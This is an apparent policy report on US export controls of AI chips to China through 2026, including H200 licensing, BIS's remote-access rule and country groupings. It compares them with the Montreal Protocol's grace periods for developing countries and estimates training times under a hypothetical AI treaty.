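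The guidance BIS issued with the announcement was, if anything, tougher on Chinese companies. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US export rules. It also told chip sellers to treat a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use.

The diffusion rule remained in the regulations, though unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed the country tiers, the control on model weights, the small-order exception and the special approvals for data-centre operators. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the two surviving parts as a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule that puts foreign-made AI chips under US jurisdiction when they depend on American technology.

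The repeal changed nothing for Chinese buyers of chips, but it ended the control under which BIS would have presumptively denied licenses to send the weights of a leading closed model to China. By then the Commerce Department already had another way to control some models. In a June 2026 letter, it treated access to certain advanced models over the internet as a controlled "release". Mayer Brown (2026) objects that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took the opposite view of software used remotely. The letter is stricter than the diffusion rule for the models it covers, because the rule had let foreign customers keep querying American models.

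### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 for China after BIS tightened its limits in 2023. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, low enough to avoid the published controls. But its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

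By then the Chinese authorities were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter ending in October 2025. In four months the US government had allowed H20 exports freely, then blocked them, then sold permission for them. It did this without moving China to another country group or changing the published limits.

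In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers. He did not include the newer Blackwell generation. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Kessler later defended the sales on similar grounds, saying that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

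This time the government's share was 25 per cent, collected as a tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips enter the United States, incur the tariff, are tested and then leave for China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share when the chips enter the country.

### What the rule of 15 January 2026 opened

BIS put the December decision into a regulation five weeks later. The rule sets limits that closely fit the two chips it names: TPP must be below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has about 20,900 and 6,000, so it narrowly meets both limits. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 has about 36,000 and 8,000, and exceeds both.

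The volume limit, half of a product's US shipments, works differently from the old national caps. In the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security measures shipments to both China and the US in total processing performance (TPP), and it counts US shipments from the product's launch until the date of the application. If a company had sold two million H200s to American customers by then, it could send up to one million to China. The cap would stop growing once American customers switched to newer chips.

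The same cap, set at half of US sales, rules out another H20, because a chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no US sales. BIS also limited the rule to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it took effect. A Chinese buyer can therefore apply for last-generation American products but not for a new product made to fit the limits.

The American laboratory that tests each shipment must not have a financial interest in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time, for any reason. An exporter whose lab is disqualified loses case-by-case review until it finds another. BIS can therefore hold up the trade without amending the rule.

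Other conditions concern what happens to the chips once they are in China. The exporter must confirm that they are not for military or intelligence use and describe the security at the buyer's site. If the buyer intends to rent the chips out, the exporter must also list the remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop a Chinese lab that rents H200s from publishing its model for anyone to download. BIS would probably struggle to detect most other breaches, since two companies in Shanghai could transfer weights without leaving any trace abroad.

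BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad. If Alibaba wants H200s for a data centre in Bangkok, BIS will presume denial, but it will consider a request for the same chips in Hangzhou on its merits. BIS gave no reason for treating the company more strictly outside China than inside it.

### How many H200s has China received?

Very few H200s reached China in the first six months. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that this included Hong Kong.

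In August, Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong would have been a convenient place to keep them. US export rules treat it as part of China, so the presumption of denial for Chinese firms abroad would not apply there.

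CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed sources who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Another source said that several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. Those deliveries would put tens of thousands of H200s in mainland China, plus any that came through intermediaries.

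Nvidia's latest figure came on 17 November, when its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. She added that "we are no longer shipping" them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

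Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. CNA reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold on the unofficial Chinese market for more than six million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost more than $22 billion. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the sources may have overstated the number. Either way, "a few tens of thousands in use on the mainland" has better support than any larger number.

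Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, so Beijing was now restricting purchases of the chip more than Washington was. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In July, according to a report in The Information that CNA cites, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should favour Chinese processors for running them. The chip's unofficial price tripled, which suggests that the companies wanted far more.

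ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, weaker chips that comply with the US limits. The orders total over $35 billion at list price, more than fourteen times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales. Nvidia may not deliver all the cards, but counting only H200s would miss much of the American computing power that China may get.

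### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought so many AI chips that these countries became some of the world's largest importers of them. Some of the chips may have been smuggled on to China, but smuggling was less necessary when renting appeared to be legal.

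The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts renting chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide companies from D:5 or Macau with more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit for Blackwell chips at about 330, which matches the B200's TPP (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333).

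Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system. For example, an operator might rent Chinese customers 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the operator runs them as one, the total is 15.8 million and the licence requirement applies.

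Exporters must now obtain information about who owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the operator cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. The prohibition can also cover a non-Chinese customer, such as a Singaporean start-up that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. BIS exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided that someone reports the arrangement. ByteDance could thus keep using rented chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot above the threshold.

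BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case. A Chinese company that buys Blackwell chips for its own subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but an operator that wants to rent the same chips to that company does not. BIS has not said what would persuade it to approve a rental, so the difference may be small. The rule also doesn't seem to cover renting from a data centre inside the United States, because the requirement applies to exporting chips or transferring them abroad.

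Data centres that were already renting above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 (90 days) to obtain a licence. Without one, they "face future export restrictions" if they continue. BIS did not say what happens to an operator that applies on time but is still waiting on that date.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act covers goods, software and technology, and renting out computing time does not send any of these to the customer. For years BIS advised companies that such services fell outside its rules. In the new rule, it treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer (in-country)", which the act covers. If a company in Bangkok installs chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI lab, it may need a licence even though the chips have not moved.

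In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of this. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the agency's powers to cloud services. A court might reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. BIS also announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government.

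BIS went further and claimed that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. That rule required a licence for sending chips abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS says the phrase has always included a Chinese customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that broke the requirement should now report themselves. National Law Review objects that BIS is making the prohibition retroactive. The May 2025 guidance partly supports this objection, because it described training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of particular military uses. That would have been an odd way to describe something BIS already considered illegal without a licence.

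### Five more countries and the Emirates

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. BIS reviews these applications case by case and considers how well the country's own export controls work. American companies such as Microsoft, and their subsidiaries, can install chips in these countries without a licence, but their suppliers must report each shipment to BIS in the following month.

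BIS can add countries to this list. It also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. These threats give countries such as Malaysia and Brazil a reason to police Chinese customers on Washington's behalf.

The United Arab Emirates received better terms. Approved buyers there need no licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists them as Emirati government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and two local companies, G42 and Core42. Approval for the two local companies ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. BIS presumes that it will approve applications from buyers who still need a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Even approved buyers remain subject to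 the new limit on renting to Chinese companies.

BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to design an AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. Factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed two ways of overcoming that presumption for designers from countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and from the five newly controlled countries. The change also affects designers from Israel, which is not a US rival. According to Holland & Knight, they cannot qualify as "authorized" designers and may face delays unless BIS has approved them individually.

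### China's reply and the bills in Congress

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 17 November that Washington had stretched the idea of national security and "arbitrarily interfered" in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It said the measures departed from the consensus between the two presidents. The ministry asked for consultation but threatened unspecified countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carries the statement. The Foreign Ministry was blunter, calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

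Both ministries complained mainly about third countries, as China had over the diffusion rule. Neither offered to let in the H200s in Hong Kong, although Beijing was keeping them out. China's government may well want its companies to be free to rent chips abroad while they use Chinese chips at home. If so, a wider US licensing policy would not by itself satisfy it.

Most of the pressure in Congress has been for tighter controls. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law as of 18 November, according to WilmerHale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved the AI OVERWATCH Act that January, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can review large arms sales. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority in buying scarce chips. Congress left it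 out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, but BIS used a similar idea a few weeks later when it made sufficient US supply a condition of H200 exports.

Any of these bills that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. BIS can revise its own rule sooner. It is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January, and the companies that run data centres in South-East Asia have obvious reasons to submit them.

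### The groups that the rules now imply

BIS no longer publishes a single ranking for AI chips, but the separate rules still sort countries. For advanced data-centre chips the groups look like this:

| Destination | Does a buyer there need a licence? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the world, including Japan, Germany, Poland and India | No | Not applicable |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved the buyer | Presumption of approval |
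| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |
| Countries in D:1 or D:4 but not in D:5, A:5 or A:6, such as Cambodia | Yes | Not under the presumption of denial for D:5 |
| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case for the H200 class shipped from the United States; otherwise presumption of denial |
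| Other D:5 countries, such as Russia and Iran | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The table is for buyers from the country in question. A Chinese-owned company needs a licence even in Germany.

The end of the diffusion rule most helped the old Tier 2 countries that did not end up on a special list. Poland and India would have had national caps, but their companies can now buy as many chips as they can afford. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries where buyers need a licence, so the worldwide system that BIS designed in January 2025 now covers only about a quarter of countries.

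China is officially in the most restricted group for AI chips, D:5, along with 21 other countries. For Blackwell chips, Chinese applications start from the same presumption of denial as Russian ones. For H200-class chips, China has not been among the most restricted countries since January 2026. The description has never applied to trade in general, since Iran, North Korea and Cuba face embargoes on most American goods, while Chinese companies can order millions of graphics cards.

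China probably still loses more from the chip controls than any other country in Group D:5. Its companies have the money and engineers to use hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which is not true of most of the others. China's one advantage over them, case-by-case review, is also easy to remove. BIS introduced it without a comment period, in a rule that took effect the day it was published, and could restore the presumption of denial the same way.

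## Does the US ranking reverse the treaty ranking?

The US ranking mostly reverses the treaty ranking for China. The Montreal Protocol gave China extra years to give up ozone-depleting chemicals, while the United States puts it in the group with the least access to AI chips. The reversal is much weaker for other developing countries. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most of them were in the middle group, alongside Switzerland and Austria. Most can now buy American AI chips without a licence.

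### Matching the two lists

Comparing the two rankings country by country requires the names of the countries in each. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 members of Tier 3 besides Macau. It omits Burma, which *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, includes among the D:5 countries. Adding Burma brings the total to 23, not counting Macau.

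FindLaw's *Appendix E to Subpart A of Part 82* reproduces a US regulation that lists the 147 developing countries with Article 5 status under the ozone treaty as of March 2014. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) also counts 147, along with 51 other parties, so the list has probably not changed. Excluding the European Union, which is one of the 51, leaves 197 parties to sort.

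| Group under the AI Diffusion Rule | Article 5 parties | Other parties | Outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (the United States and 18 partners) | 1: South Korea | 17 | Taiwan, which is not a party |
| Tier 2 (everyone else) | 125 | 31 | |
| Tier 3 (Country Group D:5 and Macau) | 21, including China | 2: Russia and Belarus | Macau, which is part of China |

The top and bottom rows look like a reversal. All but one of the treaty parties in Tier 1 had to meet the ozone deadlines early, and 21 of the 23 countries in Tier 3 could meet them late. The other two, Russia and Belarus, still get easier terms than Germany on HFCs, the newest chemicals under the treaty. In 2024 they could consume 95 per cent of their baseline, while most developed countries were limited to 60 per cent.

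Tier 2 doesn't fit the pattern. Four-fifths of its members were Article 5 parties, not far below the 91 per cent in Tier 3. Of the 147 Article 5 parties, 125 were in Tier 2 and only 21 in Tier 3. A country almost had to be rich to be in Tier 1, but it wasn't put in Tier 3 for being poor. Burundi and Switzerland, for example, were both in Tier 2 and had the same national cap on chips.

Article 5 status is also only a rough guide to wealth. Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea all have it. South Korea had later ozone deadlines than Poland and better access to chips.

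When BIS dropped the rule, a European Commission spokesman again argued that the EU was not a security risk, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. This argument was about trust, which was the right issue to raise with BIS. The rich countries in Tier 2 did not complain that Washington had misjudged their level of development.

### The five countries added in November 2026

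BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. All five are Article 5 parties, but they range in wealth from Indonesia to Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world. Four months earlier, BIS had moved another Article 5 party, the Emirates, in the opposite direction. The choice of these five therefore may not mean that the US ranking is moving closer to a reversal of the treaty ranking.

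The repeal of the diffusion rule in the same month weakened the pattern further. Even if all of the 45 or so countries where buyers now need a licence had Article 5 status, buyers in about 100 other Article 5 parties would still not need one. India and Kenya, for example, now have the same access as Germany.

Washington has restricted exports of a few AI models without ranking countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, describes a letter requiring a licence for any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to "any foreign person worldwide", so a British bank needed permission just as a Chinese one did.

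### Five points of comparison

| | Montreal Protocol | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | How soon and how far a country must cut its own production and consumption | Which chips foreign buyers may receive, and whether they need permission |
| Criterion | Developing-country status and low consumption per head | Trust: arms embargoes, the risk of diversion, and security ties |
| Who decides | The parties together, through the treaty and joint decisions | The State Department for D:5, and BIS for the other groups |
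| How a country leaves its group | It asks to leave; otherwise it keeps the status, but the extra time runs out | Washington changes its assessment |
| Purpose | To bring every country down to the same low level | To keep military and other dangerous uses of AI from some countries, and to preserve the US lead |

Cyprus has left both kinds of list. It gave up its developing-country status under the ozone treaty around the time it joined the EU, as Malta, Slovenia and Romania also did. The State Department suspended Cyprus's place on the US arms-embargo list from October 2023 to September 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) treated Cyprus as outside the US embargo group, D:5, for that reason. Although Cyprus is an EU member with a market economy, its exit from D:5 depended on a one-year suspension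 that the US could decline to renew.

North Korea is among the countries Washington trusts least under the chip controls, but its case shows how little trust matters under the ozone treaty. In 2024 it consumed 51.43 tonnes of HCFCs, weighted for ozone damage, against a limit of 50.7, and it also exceeded its production limit. The Ozone Secretariat lists both cases as "clarification pending", the same note it puts beside Namibia and Zambia for their HFCs.

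The diffusion rule does mention development. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that advanced AI could improve access to healthcare, education and food, and it restated the US commitment to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also said its special approvals for data centres would support global development. But it used none of this to sort countries. A poor country could benefit from the rule if the US trusted it, but it got no extra benefit for being poor.

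The difference in purpose is clearest over time. The grace period for CFCs, halons and several other chemicals has ended, and the secretariat's summary of duties for 2023 and 2024 lists total phase-out, apart from permitted uses, for both developed and developing countries. By contrast, US officials have never set a date by which China would have the same access to chips as Japan.

### The ozone treaty's own trade ban

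The ozone treaty was much harsher on states that stayed outside it than on developing countries. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Parties also had to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making CFCs, and to refrain from new subsidies or credit for selling them such equipment. US export controls are similar in that they restrict both chips and the machines used to make them.

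Later amendments extended the ban to other chemicals. The original treaty's accounting rules also discouraged sales to non-parties. A country normally subtracts exports when calculating its consumption, but it may not subtract exports to non-parties, so those sales count against its own allowance. For HFCs, this rule starts only in 2033.

The Montreal Protocol ranked countries in two ways. It gave developing countries more time if they joined, and its Article 4 cut off trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that did not join, whatever their income. If the US system resembles any part of the treaty, it resembles Article 4. On that reading, the US ranking does not reverse the treaty's, because both systems keep a dangerous technology from outsiders while letting members trade it.

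The likeness is limited, because a country could escape Article 4 by joining the treaty, while China cannot sign anything that would take it out of D:5. A non-party could also keep trading if it met the same limits as parties and reported its data, an exception that the US Environmental Protection Agency mentions in its rules on HCFCs. With 198 parties, the treaty now excludes almost no country from trade in the older chemicals.

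The parties also timed Article 4's trade restrictions to fit the grace period. For HCFCs, the ban on trade with countries outside the relevant amendment began for Article 5 parties on 1 January 2013, the same day as their freeze on production and consumption. Until then, the treaty let them trade in chemicals they were still free to use. Nobody has coordinated supply rules with duties in this way for AI chips.

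At least one proposed AI treaty would also divide countries into members and outsiders. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow only parties to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Each party would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. China could avoid these restrictions on non-parties by joining, regardless of how the United States viewed its government. The United States would have to accept this change from its export tiers for the draft to work as written.

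### Are duties and denied supplies comparable?

A more basic objection to the word "reversal" is that the two systems do different things to China. The ozone treaty limits what China may make and use, and China agreed to it. The United States imposed its export controls without China's consent. They limit what others may sell to China, but they don't cap how many AI chips Huawei may make for Chinese customers. On this view, the US ranking doesn't reverse the treaty ranking, because being given light obligations and being refused goods can't be compared on a common scale.

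South Korea is evidence for the objection. It had late ozone deadlines and was in Tier 1 for chips, so it did well under both systems. That could not happen if one ranking were simply the reverse of the other.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the US chip controls of October 2022 the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. It compares them with arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries that can supply sensitive goods agree to withhold them from some buyers. Such groups have always sorted buyers by trust, so the US ranking would be a continuation of the nuclear rules, even though it is a reversal of the ozone treaty's ranking.

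These are good reasons not to treat one ranking as the exact reverse of the other. But the comparison still has some use, because both systems help determine who may use a dangerous technology, how much of it, and when.

The ozone treaty caps a country's consumption, which includes imports, and a foreign export control caps the imports themselves. An export control can therefore hold consumption below the level the treaty allows. Suppose a country makes 10 units of some good, exports none and may consume up to 100 under the treaty. If foreign suppliers will sell it only 20, it can consume at most 30.

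How far this applies to AI depends on what an agreement would regulate. If it limited the computing power a country could own or use for training, the treaty and the export controls would govern the same chips, and the same arithmetic would apply almost unchanged. If it required only safety tests before a model's release, China could use a later testing deadline with whatever chips it had. China's own production also matters more for chips than the example allows, since every good chip a Chinese factory makes weakens the foreign limit.

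It is therefore fair to say that the US ranking reverses China's position in the treaty ranking, provided the agreement limits computing power, but the reversal does not hold for countries in general.

### What China did with its extra time

Lenient terms for China would be harder to defend if it had misused them before, but its record under the ozone treaty is good, with one serious lapse.

China joined in 1991, after the parties had agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. The fund has since approved well over $1 billion for projects there. In 1999 it agreed to pay $150 million towards closing China's CFC factories, and in 2013 it approved up to $385 million for ending production of HCFCs for controlled uses. In July 2007 China largely stopped making and using CFCs and halons (chemicals used in some fire extinguishers), two and a half years before its deadline but more than a decade after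 most rich countries.

The record can't show how much of this was due to the time and how much to the money, because China received both. Without the fund, old factories might still have been running when the grace period ended in 2010. Foreign companies were also ready to sell substitutes, and a Chinese refrigerator maker that switched early could keep exporting.

The lapse came after the grace period had ended. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. That year the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using it.

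In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park, Saito and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly to the area around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations that receive air from the Chinese mainland. When CFC-11 concentrations jumped at a station, they used wind models to work out where the air had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. The stations could not detect emissions from most of western China or much of the rest of the world, so the study left part of the rise unexplained.

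Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western, Saito and colleagues, 2021) put the region's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level and back at their level before the rise. Emissions of two related chemicals had started falling a year or two earlier, as expected if factories had stopped making CFC-11 while foam that already contained it went on leaking. The researchers estimated that up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 was stored in the region in 2019 than before 2013. They thought that any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery had been avoided, perhaps because scientists had reported the problem early and China's government and industry had acted.

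The studies show that a government can officially meet its deadlines while factories in its territory break the ban, and that its reports to a treaty secretariat may miss this. They do not show that Beijing ordered or approved the production. Foreign scientists detected the violation in air over South Korea because CFC-11 drifts across borders. An illegal AI training run would leave no such trace, so an AI agreement would need some other check.

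### American resistance, and China's retreat at the World Trade Organization

The United States accepted China's grace period under the ozone treaty but has objected to similar terms elsewhere. In July 1997, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from commitments or would seriously harm the US economy. Its sponsors, Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, argued that exempting developing countries would not solve climate change, because those countries' emissions were rising fast, and that it would eliminate American jobs.

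The resolution did not bind the president, and Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998. Clinton never sent it to the Senate, where it had no chance of approval. In March 2001 George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India.

Byrd-Hagel left some room for easier terms. It called for new, scheduled commitments from developing countries within the same compliance period, but did not require them to equal America's. A treaty could have passed that test by giving China a looser limit that started on the same date, but not by giving it a period with no limit. The HFC timetable is a harder case, because China's freeze came five years after the first American cut.

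The Senate approved that timetable in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27. But senators first voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration that China is not a developing country, and they told the secretary of state to propose ending its developing-country status under the treaty. So the Senate has accepted a later start for China, for chemicals that American companies were ready to replace and had good commercial reasons to want controlled. That doesn't mean it would accept one for AI, where members of Congress have mostly pressed for tighter controls on China.

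China has become less insistent on special terms. On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang said at a UN meeting in New York that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations. This treatment gives developing members longer deadlines and lighter obligations. US officials had objected for years that the world's second-largest economy could claim it.

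Li gave up little that China already had. Chinese officials said that it remained a developing country and would keep its benefits under existing agreements, and the promise applies only to the WTO. China could still ask for extra time in an AI agreement, which would be new but outside the WTO. But its negotiators would have to explain why a country that no longer needs new privileges in trade needs one in a technology where its companies are among the world's leaders. The obvious answer would be that US chip controls had put China behind, and that the request had nothing to do with its income.

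## What would happen if a treaty gave China a grace period while the controls stayed?

For some years China could train AI systems that American companies could train only with permission, but US export controls would limit its supply of chips. The value of that freedom would depend mainly on where the treaty set its threshold. China already has enough chips for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run a hundred times larger would take one of Huawei's big data centres almost ten years.

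### A hypothetical treaty

A hypothetical treaty, which no government has proposed, would require developers to admit international inspectors and get their approval before training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule would bind the United States from year 0 and China from year 10. The ten-year delay matches the basic delay for developing countries under the Montreal Protocol, and the threshold matches the one in the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The treaty would not cover chip sales, so the US controls would continue as they stood at the end of 2026.

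Chinese developers may not need the exemption for their current models. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts its size at up to a trillion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active at a time. A rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six operations per active parameter for every token, which is a word or part of one. To reach the threshold, V4 would have needed

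10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (6 × 37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens

or about 450 trillion. Developers have usually reported training on tens of trillions, so V4 was probably well below the threshold, even allowing for later stages of training. The exemption would matter for the larger models that Chinese companies might want to train over the next decade.

### Ten and a half years on rented chips

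Suppose a Chinese company tries to use its freedom by renting American chips abroad. A data centre can supply up to 758 H100s before the licence requirement applies. At 40 per cent of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, they would give:

Speed: 758 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

Time: 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about 10.6 years

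A company that started the run on the first day of the grace period would finish about seven months after the period ended. With 50,000 H100s, the same run takes about 58 days.

Training with 8-bit numbers could at best halve these times. Renting 758 chips from each of several data centres would not help, because BIS adds up the chips at linked sites. The limit also applies to all of a data centre's restricted customers combined, according to WilmerHale, so two Chinese companies renting from the same operator would have to share the 758 chips unless BIS licensed more.

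### The chips China already has

Chinese companies have other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known source of supply as of early 2026, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed).

| Source | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
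| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, gave almost the same total, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

Not counting rented chips, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 36 times as many as the 50,000-chip cluster above. They are spread over many sites, and some, such as Nvidia's H20, are better at running models than training them. But at least one Chinese site is large enough by itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks big data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus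 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

At 40 per cent utilisation, training runs of three sizes would take:

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 10<sup>28</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented without a licence | 758 | 10.6 years | 106 years | 1,060 years |
| Example above | 50,000 | 58 days | 1.6 years | 16 years |
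| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 36 days | 1 year | 9.9 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1,160,000 | 2.5 days | 25 days | 8 months |

The Horinger figures are probably too favourable, because Huawei's software gets less out of its chips than Nvidia's does. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Even if Horinger got only 20 per cent out of its chips, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 72 days.

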